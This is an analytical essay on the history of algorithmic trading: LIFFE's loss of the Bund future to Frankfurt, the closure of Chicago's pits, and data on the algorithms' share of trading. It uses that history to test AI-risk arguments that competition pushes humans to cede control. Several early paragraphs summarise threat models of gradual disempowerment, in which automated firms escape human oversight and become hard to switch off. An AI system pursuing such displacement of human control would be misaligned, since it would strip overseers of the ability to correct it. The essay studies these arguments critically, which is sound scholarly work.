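# Algorithmic trading as a historical test of how competition hands decisions to machines

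## What was handed over to machines, and what theory could it test?

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, without a person entering them. In the early 1970s people made almost all of these decisions in the markets for stocks, currencies and futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now). Many of them traded by open outcry, using voice and hand signals in an exchange's pit or on its floor. By the 2010s programs made most of the decisions about individual orders, and the floors had largely emptied. The industry body FIA (2013) quoted Gary Gensler, then chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, as describing a "fundamental shift" from human-based to highly automated trading.

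The change interests people outside finance because some writers on artificial intelligence expect something similar to happen much more widely. They expect competing firms and governments that let machines decide to do better, and the rest to follow or disappear. Most of the evidence on that forecast is not yet available. In trading, the handover is largely complete, and exchanges and regulators kept records of it. But "computers took over the markets" can mean several different things, and the records are useful only if it is clear which of these they measure.

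### How a trade happens

Most large exchanges now run a limit order book, an electronic list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices, and match incoming orders against it. Suppose one trader offers to buy 400 shares of a company at $20.00, while others offer to sell 500 at $20.02 and 700 at $20.03. The two-cent gap between the best prices is the bid–ask spread, a basic cost of trading. An investor who wants 1,000 shares at once must buy 500 at $20.02 and 500 at $20.03, so the purchase itself pushes the price up. A more patient investor could offer to buy at $20.01 and would pay less if a seller accepted, but might not find one.

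Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and who earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker who buys at $20.00 and sells at $20.02 makes two cents a share. If good news about the company comes out and the market maker has not yet raised the $20.02 offer, a faster trader can buy at that price and sell higher a moment later. This is called latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event in the market and a trader's response to it. Speed benefits both the trader trying to hit the old price and the market maker trying to withdraw it in time, so each has a reason to buy more speed when the other does.

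Most investors, such as pension funds, reach the market through a broker, a firm that handles orders for clients. A fund's investment committee might decide to sell 200,000 shares of one company because it wants less exposure to that industry. The fund may make this kind of decision, about what to own, only a few times a year. Somebody must then decide whether to sell today or over the week, and how urgently. Each order requires further decisions: when to send it, its price and size, which venue to use if several exchanges trade the stock, and whether to cancel or reprice it when the market moves. One decision by the committee can lead to thousands of these smaller ones.

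### Screens, execution algorithms and high-frequency trading

People often confuse electronic trading, execution algorithms and high-frequency trading (HFT). Electronic trading means only that computers transmit and match orders; a person may still choose every detail of an order. An execution algorithm splits a large order, such as a pension fund's sale of 200,000 shares, into small ones to reduce the cost of selling. It may follow the day's trading volume so that no single order stands out, but a person has already decided to sell. HFT is algorithmic trading by firms that trade for themselves at very high speed and hold positions for seconds or minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* describes such firms as generally seeking a small profit on each trade, by market making or by exploiting price differences between venues. In HFT, the program also decides whether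 to buy or sell. People write the program, set its limits and can switch it off, but they don't choose the individual positions.

Electronic trading made automated trading possible, but a market can move to screens while people still make most of the trades, so the arrival of screens is not a reliable date for the handover to machines. *Electronic trading in fixed income markets* (2016), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, credits the rise of electronic trading with enabling more automated trading in bonds. Haynes and Roberts's *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019), a study from the CFTC's economics office, divides volume on the exchanges of CME Group, the big Chicago futures company, into non-electronic, manual on screen, and automated. Between November 2016 and October 2018, about 99% of volume in both dairy and currency futures was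 electronic. Programs accounted for 84.4% of volume in currencies but only 22.9% in dairy, where people at screens accounted for 75.9%.

### Two official definitions of automated trading

The US futures figures come from a label attached to every order. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) explains the labelling rule, which has applied to orders on the exchange's main electronic interface since June 2011. An order is automated if a system generates it, routes it, or both, "without human intervention". It is manual if an individual enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the matching engine. So when a person types a large order into an execution algorithm, the orders that reach the market count as automated, because the algorithm generates them.

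By contrast, the EU's main securities markets directive, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, with limited or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interpreted that phrase in February 2026. Under the *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the algorithm needs to determine only one parameter: whether to start the order, its timing, its price, its quantity, or how to manage it after submission. The trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader must approve each order before it goes out. ESMA excludes programs that only choose a venue, handle paperwork after the trade, or alert a trader to an opportunity. The briefing is not binding, and its purpose is supervision. ESMA wanted to prevent firms from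 arguing that human sign-off exempts them from the rules on testing and controls.

| What happens | CME Group's label | EU law as ESMA reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A trader types an order and sends it whole | Manual | Not algorithmic |
| A program flags an opportunity, a trader decides on and types the order | Manual | Not algorithmic |
| A program sets price and size, a trader approves the order | Unclear | Algorithmic |
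| A trader types a large order into an execution algorithm | Automated | Algorithmic |
| A program generates and sends orders unaided | Automated | Algorithmic |

CME and ESMA differ on the middle row. CME's wording supports either reading there, since approval looks like human intervention, but the rule also covers "any order generated by a computer system". The larger difference is probably the unit being classified. CME labels each order, so a trader who types some orders and automates others appears in both columns, and an analyst can calculate the automated share. ESMA classifies the whole firm, which counts as engaging in algorithmic trading even if it automates only a little.

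The two definitions therefore give very different results. ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as "an exception nowadays". Haynes and Roberts report that, under CME's label, people at screens still accounted for 25.1% of volume in stock-index futures and 41.3% in agricultural futures in 2016–2018. The markets and years differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But a theory that predicts how far automation will go needs to specify what it is counting, because the ceiling (the level below 100% at which the automated share stops rising) could be quite different under the two definitions.

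Even under a single definition, the same market can yield different percentages for automated trading, because every trade has two sides. If programs account for 70% of all sides and the sides are paired at random, 49% of trades have a program on both sides and 91% have one on at least one side. Figures of this kind also don't show who decided what to own. The pension fund's sale counts as automated in both Chicago and Europe, although a committee of people chose to make it.

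### The competitive delegation thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the forecast that trading might test. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought, and that AI removes this dependence gradually, without a sudden takeover. In their account, competition drives the change, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight decides more slowly and less well than rivals that cede control to AI systems, and may cease to be competitive. They write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not". They also expect regulation to lag, and they expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that machines look likely to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. They cite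 trading as one of the few areas where people have already delegated some choices to machines.

They quote Critch and Russell (2023) for an account of how this might unfold, from *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. In its "production web" story, software first helps managers and then ends up doing their jobs. Automated companies work faster and cheaper. Some firms keep human workers on principle and fall behind, until almost every company has either closed or automated fully. Two pressures drive the process. Automating speeds up a company's internal work, and automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they respond faster. People cannot agree on when or how far to slow down. Eventually the automated companies supply one another in a closed loop and have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

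An exchange can test the first of those pressures better than the second, because an order book matches orders by price and other fixed rules, so a fast trader cannot simply refuse to deal with slow ones. Trading data can provide evidence on the story's mechanism, the claim that competition by itself is enough to move decisions from people to machines, but they cannot confirm or refute its dark ending.

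Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from evolutionary theory. Where systems vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, selection favours the ones that spread best, whatever anyone intended. The point most relevant to trading is about oversight. People check a machine's output carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without a correction. Companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted". This argument differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues partly in emphasis, but the difference matters for the evidence. Managers under pressure may change their minds and automate, whereas selection can spread automation without anyone changing their mind, because the firms that refuse shrink while the others grow.

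*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the separate claim that no competitor can stop automating alone. It gives military examples in which each side's choice to automate is reasonable given what the other may do, but both end up worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this claim formally for firms that replace workers. Each firm sees its own savings but not the full loss of customer spending that all the firms cause together, so automation looks more profitable to each firm than it is for the economy. The model has only one sector, one period and identical firms, and the problem arises mainly in fragmented industries rather than those with dominant companies.

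Competition may already be leading AI companies to hand decisions to machines. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes competitive pressure pushing them to delegate their own research to AI agents, and it distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to pursue. The same distinction is useful for studying trading, where an execution algorithm does the work and a committee still decides what to pursue.

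### What trading can check

Several writers already use trading as a warning. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls it a precedent for gradual loss of control. A single crash is weak evidence for a theory about decades of competition, but the theory makes other predictions that can be tested against the longer record.

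If each firm that delegates to machines pushes its rivals to do the same, the automated share should rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. A firm that holds out loses little while few rivals have automated, but it loses more with each one that does, and the rise slows once few firms are left to convert. This curve is a weak test because almost any useful invention spreads this way, including ones that nobody adopts out of fear. The level at which the share settles is more informative. Critch and Russell's story ends close to 100%, so a share that settled well below that would need explaining.

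What happened to traders who did not automate is a sharper test. If the theory is right, they made less money because others had automated, and then either automated too or left. Profits among traders with programs are not enough to show this, and neither is a rising share of automated trading. Haynes and Roberts could not tell from their totals whether most of the growth in trades with programs on both sides came from manual traders switching over or from already automated firms trading more. Answering that requires records of particular traders and firms. If it is also true that nobody can stop alone, an exchange or firm that slows down by itself should lose business to those that do not.

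Private gains should also fade. If everyone automates to keep up, the early advantage disappears but firms still bear the cost of keeping up. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* predicts a similar outcome for rival armies, where "no one gains much of an advantage". In a market, the lost profit must go to others, possibly to suppliers of faster equipment or, through narrower spreads, to ordinary investors. Falling profits for trading firms would therefore fit the thesis without showing that anybody was worse off.

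If the theory is right, regulation should come late. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the production web story, governments require human oversight only after automated companies control most manufacturing. Testing this for trading mostly means comparing the dates of automation with the dates of regulation, although a late rule may also mean that regulators saw no harm earlier.

The theory predicts that taking decisions back from machines will be hard, and harder as time passes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once machines set the pace, people need more of them just to keep up, and that the losses from switching them off grow each year. This is the most worrying of the predictions and the hardest to check, because it can only be tested where someone has tried to reverse the change. An exchange that brought its human traders back and lost its customers would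 be good evidence. If no exchange wanted them back, their absence is little evidence of how hard it would have been to bring them back.

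## How were human floor traders displaced?

At the start of 1998, a futures order still passed through several people before it reached the pit. *Electronic Trading on Futures Exchanges* (Sarkar and Tozzi, 1998), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, describes the process. The customer telephoned a broker, who time-stamped the order and wrote a ticket. The broker sent the order to a booth on the exchange floor, where someone wrote a second ticket and a clerk carried it to a trader in the pit. The trader shouted the order and agreed a price with another trader, and both wrote down the trade. Sometimes their records differed, and someone had to reconcile them later. On an electronic exchange, the customer or broker typed the order into a terminal and a central computer matched it.

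Trading on screens made the clerk, the runner and the second ticket unnecessary, but people at keyboards still made the trades. Programs took over from them later in some markets, and in others the two changes overlapped. The move to screens emptied the floors, so most of this section covers that change.

### American shares, 1971–2007

Nasdaq began in 1971 as a set of screens showing dealers' prices for shares that traded off the exchanges. A broker could compare dealers at a glance but still had to telephone one to trade. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where the largest companies were listed, automated the delivery of orders instead. From 1976 its DOT system did the messenger's job of taking small orders to the floor, but the specialist, the member who ran the market in a given stock, still handled them.

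Instinet had used computers to match buyers directly with sellers for large investors since 1969, but it stayed on the margins for a long time. During the crash of October 1987, many Nasdaq dealers did not answer their telephones, and Nasdaq afterwards required them to accept small orders automatically. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, began requiring dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own. If a dealer quoted a better price on a private network, the public had to be able to see that price too. Private electronic networks such as Island and Archipelago could now compete for ordinary orders.

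Regulation ATS, which the SEC adopted in December 1998, settled the networks' legal position. They could register as brokers and avoid the duties of an exchange, but a network with at least 5% of the trading in a stock had to publish its best displayed prices. The SEC estimated at the time that such systems handled more than 20% of orders in Nasdaq shares and about 4% of orders in exchange-listed shares.

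The NYSE's floor had a protection that Nasdaq's dealers lacked. Under the rules that linked the exchanges, a venue was not supposed to trade at a worse price than another exchange was showing. Because the NYSE often showed the best price, a rival that could execute orders instantly by computer gained little from its speed. It had to either match the NYSE's price or send the order to New York and wait for a person on the floor to respond.

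Decimal prices made floor trading less profitable before anyone removed that protection. Until 2001, US share prices moved in sixteenths of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. The NYSE completed its change to cents in January 2001, and Nasdaq followed by April. Anyone could then undercut a specialist by a penny. Standing orders also spread over more prices, so fewer shares were available at each one, and large investors had more reason to split their orders. Splitting orders and repricing them a cent at a time is tedious work that a program can do easily.

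Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and brought into force for trading during 2007, ended the protection of prices that needed a person's response. The new rule still stopped venues from ignoring better prices elsewhere, but only when a computer could trade against those prices immediately. The NYSE responded with its Hybrid market, introduced between October 2006 and January 2007. Until then, it had executed only fairly small orders automatically. Hybrid lifted most of the limits on automatic execution and let the electronic book trade without waiting for the specialist, which cut the usual time for an immediate order from about ten seconds to less than one.

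The NYSE lost market share despite automating. By late 2009 it handled only 36% of trades in NYSE-listed shares, down from about 75% nearly four years earlier. Direct Edge and BATS, two electronic venues only about five years old, each had roughly a tenth of all US share trading. This partly fits the competitive delegation thesis, in which faster rivals take business from a slower incumbent. But the faster rivals had existed for years, and they made little headway in NYSE stocks until a regulator changed which prices counted.

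### The German bond future, 1997–98

The contest between London and Frankfurt is a cleaner case because the two exchanges offered nearly the same product, one by voice and the other by screen. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) opened in 1982 on the Chicago model. In 1988 it added a future on the Bund, the ten-year German government bond, which soon became its largest contract. A consortium of German banks then set up the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB, later Eurex) in Frankfurt, which had no trading floor. In January 1997 LIFFE had about 65% of trading in Bund futures, and by October 1998 it had almost none. Pirrong (2005) reports this loss in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* and uses trade-by-trade data from both exchanges to investigate why it happened.

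For most of the 1990s, screen trading did not seem to be winning. DTB had 19% of the market in 1991 and 24% in 1993. Hodson (1999), LIFFE's former chief executive, recalls in his lecture *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* that DTB's share stayed at around 30% for years while its terminals were only in Germany. In March 1996 DTB opened access to its screens from London, and a year later the CFTC allowed it to install terminals in America. DTB extended its trading hours to match London's in August 1997. By that October, ten US brokers had terminals and accounted for 18% of DTB's Bund volume.

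DTB then waived its trading fee on the Bund from 1 September 1997 to the end of the year, and LIFFE followed on 18 September. On 1 January 1998 DTB abolished entry and annual fees for full members and market makers, and capped each user's trading fees at 4,500 Deutschmarks. LIFFE cut its charge from 42p to 25p per contract for each side of the trade from 1 April (Paterson, 1998, *Liffe cuts fees as battle with Frankfurt escalates*). DTB responded by offering LIFFE's members a free six-month trial of its system.

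By then most of the business had gone. The monthly figures below combine Pirrong's data with two 1998 newspaper reports, Hulse's *The end of Liffe as we know it* and Verity's *Liffe still losing ground to rival*.

| Month | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | about 65% | Pirrong |
| December 1997 | about 60% | Pirrong |
| January 1998 | 43.5% | Hulse |
| February 1998 | 39% | Hulse |
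| March 1998 | about 30% | Verity |
| April 1998 | 19% | Verity |
| June 1998 | below 18% | Pirrong |
| July 1998 | below 5% | Pirrong |
| October 1998 | below 0.1% | Pirrong |

Newspapers put LIFFE's share in the summer of 1997 at 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Pirrong's figures and probably too high. But nobody disputes that the decline accelerated. LIFFE lost about five percentage points in all of 1997, then 17 points in January 1998 alone. On the Friday in June 1998 when that month's contract expired, the floor traders held a minute's silence. The Independent reported that just over 31,000 contracts traded in London that day, mostly from traders rolling positions over to the next expiry, compared with more than 270,800 in Frankfurt.

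### Why all the trading went to one place

Traders want to be where other traders are, because a large order moves the price less when many people are willing to take the other side. If some traders leave for another venue, trading becomes a little more expensive for those who stay, and some of them leave too. Economists call such a market "tippy" because small differences between venues can send all the business to one of them.

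Pirrong measured this using the bid–ask spread and price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size pushes the price. The spread hardly changed in either city until the spring of 1998, and London's was if anything slightly narrower. Price impact in Frankfurt fell gradually during 1997 and drew level with London's by November or December. London's then rose steeply from March 1998.

The relation between volume and price impact helps explain the sudden collapse. Price impact barely changed when daily volume fell from 200,000 contracts to 120,000, but rose a great deal when volume fell further to 40,000. An exchange could therefore lose a lot of business with little visible damage to its market before the market deteriorated quickly. If LIFFE's managers were watching the quality of their prices in the autumn of 1997, they would have had some reason for calm.

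Traders' costs included exchange fees as well as price impact. With both counted, a trade of 100 contracts was still about $4 per contract cheaper in London in October 1997. In November it became about 15 cents per contract cheaper in Frankfurt, and after the January fee cut about 50 cents cheaper for firms that reached the cap. By March, Frankfurt's advantage on a trade of 200 contracts was $6 per contract. Pirrong had to infer the size of LIFFE's trades because the exchange's own figures were unreliable, and he thinks his method overstates the differences for large trades. Still, the shift in Frankfurt's favor is clear enough, and its timing fits the jump in market share. He estimates that a difference of around 3% of total trading costs was enough to tip the market.

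A floor also cost more to run than a screen-based system. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a contract by open outcry cost about three times as much as on a screen, counting labour and equipment. DTB calculated that LIFFE's labour costs for the Bund were two to three times its own. DTB was an interested party, but its figures are consistent with LIFFE's later experience. *Bleak futures for Liffe locals as pits close* (Gledhill, 1999) reported that screens generally cut the cost of trading futures at LIFFE by about 70%.

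The floor seems to have traded about as well as the screen. *Electronic versus open outcry markets* (Breedon and Holland, 1998), a Bank of England study, found that variable trading costs were similar in the two cities and that both markets contributed about equally to setting the price. Pirrong found that, on days with similar volume, a trade of a given size moved the price less on London's floor. He suggests that pit traders could see whom they were dealing with, which made it harder for someone with private information to exploit them. The floor lost because it was expensive and because, once enough customers had left, its market was no longer deep.

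DTB needed help as well as low costs, because a new exchange with little volume has high price impact, which keeps traders away. The German banks that owned DTB got it past this stage by sending it their own orders for years, and German members still accounted for 80.8% of its volume in 1997. Hodson gives most of the credit to the spread of DTB's terminals abroad, while Pirrong stresses running costs and fees, but the two explanations fit together fairly well. On Pirrong's figures, if DTB had made its January fee cut six months earlier, before the foreign terminals and other new business had built up its volume, it still would not have been cheaper for most larger trades.

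Pirrong concludes that an entrant will rarely take a futures contract from an established exchange, because it needs both a core of loyal customers and an incumbent that is slow to respond. Eurex had neither when it entered the US market for Treasury futures a few years later. The Chicago Board of Trade cut its fees just before the launch, and Eurex won only a trivial share in its first months. But the Board of Trade was also trading on screens by then, so its success is poor evidence that a trading floor could have withstood an electronic rival.

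### LIFFE votes, then closes its own floor

LIFFE's slowness to adopt electronic trading had a good deal to do with its ownership by members, many of whom made their living on the floor. In July 1997 its board met to choose between putting most of its resources into electronic trading and backing the pits. The elected directors split 10–10, and the two outside directors and Hodson broke the tie in favour of screens. Even those who expected to move eventually thought it was too soon. That same month, LIFFE publicly announced that open outcry would remain its main trading method for the foreseeable future.

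Eleven months later, on 9 June 1998, members cast 98% of their votes for electronic trading. Hodson wondered in his lecture whether a firmer decision at the hotel could have kept the Bund in London. On his most hopeful timetable, members might have begun testing a system for bonds in the second quarter of 1998. That would probably have been too late, because LIFFE's share was already down to 19% in April. LIFFE seems to have missed a better opportunity in January, when it could have matched DTB's fees without any new technology.

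The rest of the floor closed for a different reason, since LIFFE still dominated futures on short-term interest rates. In May 1998 a spokesperson told Verity that no electronic system could replicate those pits. When LIFFE began offering these futures on its new electronic system, LIFFE CONNECT, alongside the floor, customers at first preferred the pits. The Independent's *Liffe clients stick with pits* reported that only about a quarter of trading in short sterling, the future on British interest rates, had moved to the screen. By late October 1999 more than half of trading in this group of contracts was electronic, and LIFFE (1999) announced that the pits would close on 19 November. It had planned a transition of several months, and floor traders protested that the exchange was rushing to save money.

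LIFFE had set aside £81 million for the move to screens and made a pre-tax loss of £64 million for 1998, and its new chairman was halving the staff. No rival had taken its interest-rate futures, so customers had not left those pits as they had left the Bund pit. Management had seen the exchange lose Bund trading by waiting, so it closed the floor while it still had business. Financial options left the floor after 28 April 2000. The last pits, for commodities such as cocoa and coffee, shut on 24 November 2000.

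Banks helped empty the floor quickly once they could trade on screens. One bank trader told Gledhill that it was "impossible" to keep one team on the floor and another at the screens. A half-empty pit still needed a full set of clerks and booths, and every bank that left made the pit less useful to those that remained. In Paris, the Matif exchange's floor cleared within days of the exchange going electronic. Hong Kong's futures exchange, which had moved its other products to screens in 1997, closed its floor on 2 June 2000, according to HKEX's *Last Day of Floor Trading Marks the End of an Era* (2000).

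### Chicago's slower route

Chicago had electronic trading earlier but took far longer to give up its pits. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched its Globex system in 1992 for after-hours trading, so that it would not compete with members in the pits. The Chicago Board of Trade had a similar system, Project A, and gave its full members 70% of the system's profits to overcome their resistance. In 1997, volume grew 118% on Globex and 143% on Project A, while total volume grew 13.4% at the CME and 9.1% at the Board of Trade.

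That year CME also introduced the E-mini, a small version of its future on the S&P 500 share index, with electronic trading around the clock for small orders. Sarkar and Tozzi noted its record first day of nearly 8,000 contracts, but thought electronic systems were unlikely to replace floor traders' skill with large and complex orders "anytime soon". Their paper appeared in January 1998, the month DTB's share of Bund futures trading passed 50%. Their forecast proved poor for London, though it was more accurate for parts of Chicago.

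By 2005 open outcry accounted for about 30% of volume in Chicago, according to The Trade's *Farewell open outcry*, and a former floor trader interviewed for the article called the floor dead by 2004. The exchange was slow to close the pits. In February 2015 CME Group, which by then owned both Chicago exchanges and the main New York futures exchanges, announced that the pits had fallen to 1% of its futures volume and that most of them would close (CME Group, 2015). Saito's *CME to close most futures pits* counted twenty futures and options pits due to close in Chicago and New York. Their last day was 6 July 2015. The S&P 500 futures pit stayed open because traders in the neighbouring options pit used it.

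The New York options floor lasted another eighteen months. Its average daily volume fell by 53% to 7,500 contracts after the 2015 announcement, and CME Group ended trading there on 30 December 2016. A hedge fund partner who had worked with the floor's traders told Fortune (2016) that its population had "dwindled to almost nothing". In Chicago, the remaining pits closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in May 2021 CME Group (2021) announced that all but one would stay shut.

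LIFFE's Bund pit collapsed in about seven months, while Chicago's pits declined over more than twenty years. Much of the difference is probably due to who ran the electronic market. In London, traders who switched to electronic trading took their business to another exchange, so LIFFE lost the income. In Chicago, the exchange collected fees either way, so it could let customers leave the pits at their own pace and close them when hardly anyone remained. A model that treats every handover as a race between rivals would therefore fit London but not Chicago.

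A few floors still operate in 2026. The NYSE keeps one, CME Group has a single pit for options on short-term US interest rates, and Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, also has a floor. Traders Magazine's *Cboe Enhances Trading Floor Visitor Experience with Opening of New Customer Experience* (2026), a press release from 3 December, announces a new centre for guests who come to ring the opening bell, though a visitor centre doesn't show how much trading takes place there. The futures floors have largely gone, while several of the remaining floors trade options, where an order may combine several contracts and people still negotiate the price of the whole order.

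### What happened to the people

The best headcount of a collapsing floor covers LIFFE's "locals", who traded with their own money. Their number fell from about 600 at the peak to fewer than 150 by August 1999, according to Gledhill, whose figures look like rounded estimates. The usual figures for the NYSE are also press estimates, and they fall from several thousand people on the floor around 2000 to fewer than a thousand by the mid-2010s. Clerks, runners and brokers' staff account for much of the difference between counts, and screen trading eliminated their jobs most completely.

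The price of the right to trade on a floor should show what people thought that right was worth. LIFFE's shares carried it, and by August 1998 they had lost up to 75% of their value. NYSE seat prices are harder to interpret. A seat sold for $2.65 million in 1999, less than $1 million at the start of 2005, and a record $4 million that December. The floor had not recovered, but in April 2005 the NYSE had agreed to merge with Archipelago, an electronic network, and become a listed company, so a seat was about to become shares in an increasingly electronic exchange. Members who owned seats could therefore gain from automation even if it ended their work on the floor, while clerks who owned none could not. Anyone using seat prices to measure displacement has to separate the value of trading on the floor from the value of owning part of the exchange.

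The number of specialist firms on the NYSE fell from more than fifty in 1987 to seven by 2004, before the Hybrid market arrived. Specialists needed more capital as volumes grew, which favoured larger firms, and decimal prices cut what they earned on each trade. In 2008 the exchange replaced the role with the designated market maker, which has fewer privileges. Automated matching ended the specialist's old position, but most of the mergers between specialist firms had other causes or were at most made in anticipation of it.

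Nobody seems to have followed the displaced traders systematically, so accounts of where they went are mostly anecdotal. While the floor was still open, one LIFFE trader predicted to Hulse that a quarter would trade by computer, a quarter go back to driving cabs, a quarter be out of work and a quarter retire. Hodson remembered growing numbers of locals making a good living on the screen, taking larger positions and holding them for longer. Gledhill found a young local who moved to a screen and lost about £750,000 on a single bet on British government bonds.

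Both outcomes are plausible, given what pit traders were good at. They watched faces to see who was nervous and reacted to orders as they arrived. Many knew little about the bonds and interest rates behind the contracts. One insider told Hulse that most of them "could be trading sausages". Screen trading was anonymous, so traders could no longer see each other's faces, and knowledge of the market mattered more. David Kyte, an independent trader who had once championed open outcry, learned to use the screen and urged others to retrain. When CME closed the New York floor, it made a modest effort to help by setting aside space in the same building for traders who wanted to trade electronically.

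### From a person at a screen to a program

LIFFE's floor traders lost mostly to other human traders. Frankfurt's members typed their orders at terminals, and contemporary accounts of the battle don't describe programs as playing a significant part. The locals who left the pit moved to keyboards, and the young trader who lost £750,000 made that trading decision himself. European futures trading had left the floor before programs became the main concern.

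Futures trading had to become electronic before programs could take part, because a program can't call out orders in a pit. It needs machine-readable prices and a way to send orders to another computer, and an electronic exchange provides both.

New York followed that order less neatly. In the 1980s, large firms were already using computers to send whole lists of orders through DOT to the specialists, who executed them on the floor. By the time the NYSE's Hybrid market opened the book to instant trading in 2006–07, brokers had been offering execution algorithms for years and high-frequency firms were active on the electronic networks, so many programs were ready to use it. In Chicago, the second change was well under way on Globex while the pits were still open, so the pit closures of 2015 and 2021 came far too late to mark when either handover happened.

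The Bund figures show how fast traders can change venue, but they would be a misleading measure of how fast people hand decisions to programs. LIFFE's share fell from 60% to almost nothing because every departure made the pit worse for those who remained, and two venues could not easily share the business. People and programs can trade in the same order book, so there is no similar reason to expect the automated share to reach 100%.

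## How fast did the algorithms' share grow, and where did it stop?

Programs' share of US futures volume rose from about 65% in the two years to October 2016 to about 70% in the next two years, based on the sum of the product groups that Haynes and Roberts report. Currencies had the highest share of any main group, at 84.4%, and farm products the lowest, at 55.5%. The fastest well-documented rise came earlier, on a currency platform called EBS, where programs did not trade before 2003 but were on at least one side of most trades by the end of 2007.

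The available series measure different things, from orders to value traded, and some cover only high-frequency trading. The differences between these measures are often larger than the changes over time.

### Currencies on EBS

In the mid-2000s, banks that dealt in currencies traded with one another mainly on two electronic platforms, Reuters and EBS. Most euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading took place on EBS, which only dealing banks could use until 2003. Traders at first entered orders on an EBS keyboard, but EBS later let approved users connect computers directly. It recorded whether a person or a computer had sent each instruction. Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues used these records in *Rise of the Machines* to count algorithmic trades. Researchers studying the NYSE had used the flow of electronic messages as a rough substitute for such a count.

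By the end of 2007, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of trading volume in euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80% in euro-yen. These figures include trades in which a computer posted the price (the maker), accepted it (the taker), or did both.

A short calculation gives the programs' share of all sides, which is the measure the CFTC's economists use for futures. Call this share *a*, and suppose that makers and takers meet at random. The chance that neither side is a program is then (1 − *a*)², so

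1 − (1 − *a*)² = 0.6, which gives *a* = 1 − √0.4 ≈ 0.37.

Programs therefore did a little over a third of the trading when they were on at least one side of about 60% of it. The random-pairing assumption implies that *a*², or about 14% of volume, had a computer on both sides, which fits the 10–15% that Chaboud and colleagues report. It also implies that the two mixed pairings were equally common, as they were in euro-dollar and dollar-yen. The paper describes trades between two people as slightly less than half of volume, which suggests that the 60% is rounded up a little. If the true figure was 55%, *a* falls to 0.33 and *a*² to 0.11, so the programs' share of sides was probably about 35%.

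For euro-yen, the same calculation gives *a* ≈ 0.55. Computers should then have traded with each other in about 31% of volume and people with each other in 20%, and computer-to-computer trades did outnumber human-to-human ones. But the two mixed pairings were not equal, because the most common trade was a computer taking a person's price. Chaboud and colleagues think this was arbitrage between three currencies. The euro-yen rate should match the rate obtained by going through the dollar, and when it briefly doesn't, a program can detect the gap and trade before people do. The difference between the mixed pairings hardly affects the estimate. If computers were 65% of takers and 43% of makers, for example, their share of sides would be 54% instead of 55%.

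Algorithms went from nothing to about a third of all trading on EBS in roughly four years, but that is not a good measure of how quickly traders give up manual trading. The rise began when EBS allowed algorithmic trading. About half of the algorithmic volume is thought to have come from hedge funds and similar professional traders. EBS did not let them trade manually until shortly before the paper was written, so they had no manual trading there to give up. The other half came from banks, which did trade manually. If that split is right, automation by existing users accounted for only about 18% of all trade sides by the end of 2007.

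*Monitoring of fast-paced electronic markets*, a 2018 report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), says algorithms submitted an estimated 70% of orders on EBS. The 60% for 2007 measures something different, so the two figures don't show that growth had nearly stopped. Programs often send many orders for each one that trades, so their share of trading could have been well under 70%. It could also have been well above the 35% or so of sides that they had in 2007.

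EBS had also become less representative of the currency market. According to the BIS, trading had spread to many other venues, and the largest banks were matching more of their customers' orders internally. The BIS also estimates that more than 70% of spot currency trading (for immediate delivery) had been electronic since 2013. That share is close to the EBS figure for automated trading, but it covers all electronic trading, whether automated or not.

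### US futures, 2012–2018

The CFTC's staff have used CME's order label to measure the algorithms' share in three periods of about two years each. A proposed rule on automated trading, CFTC (2015), covers the first period, which ended in October 2014, and Haynes and Roberts cover the next two.

Over the three periods, the automated share rose from almost 80% to 84.4% in currencies, from 62% to 73.7% in share indexes, and from about 47% to 67.6% in metals. In farm products it rose from at least 38% to 55.5%. The less automated markets gained most, so the gap between currencies and farm products narrowed from about 42 points to 29. In livestock alone, the share rose from 45.8% to 59.5% between the last two periods. Markets Media (2017) reported that farmers and ranchers thought automated trading was making the futures market less useful.

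The CFTC's figures for 2012–14 are probably shares of sides, like the later figures, although the CFTC described them as the share of volume with a program "on at least one side". If that description were literally correct, the first period would not be comparable with the others. But in the same document, the CFTC reported that programs were on both sides more than half the time in "highly liquid product categories", which almost certainly include interest rates. If only 67% of interest-rate volume had a program on any side, and over half had one on both, then fewer than 17% of trades could have paired a program with a person. In the next period, 39.7% of trades in ten-year US Treasury futures did, and a change that large in two years is hard to believe.

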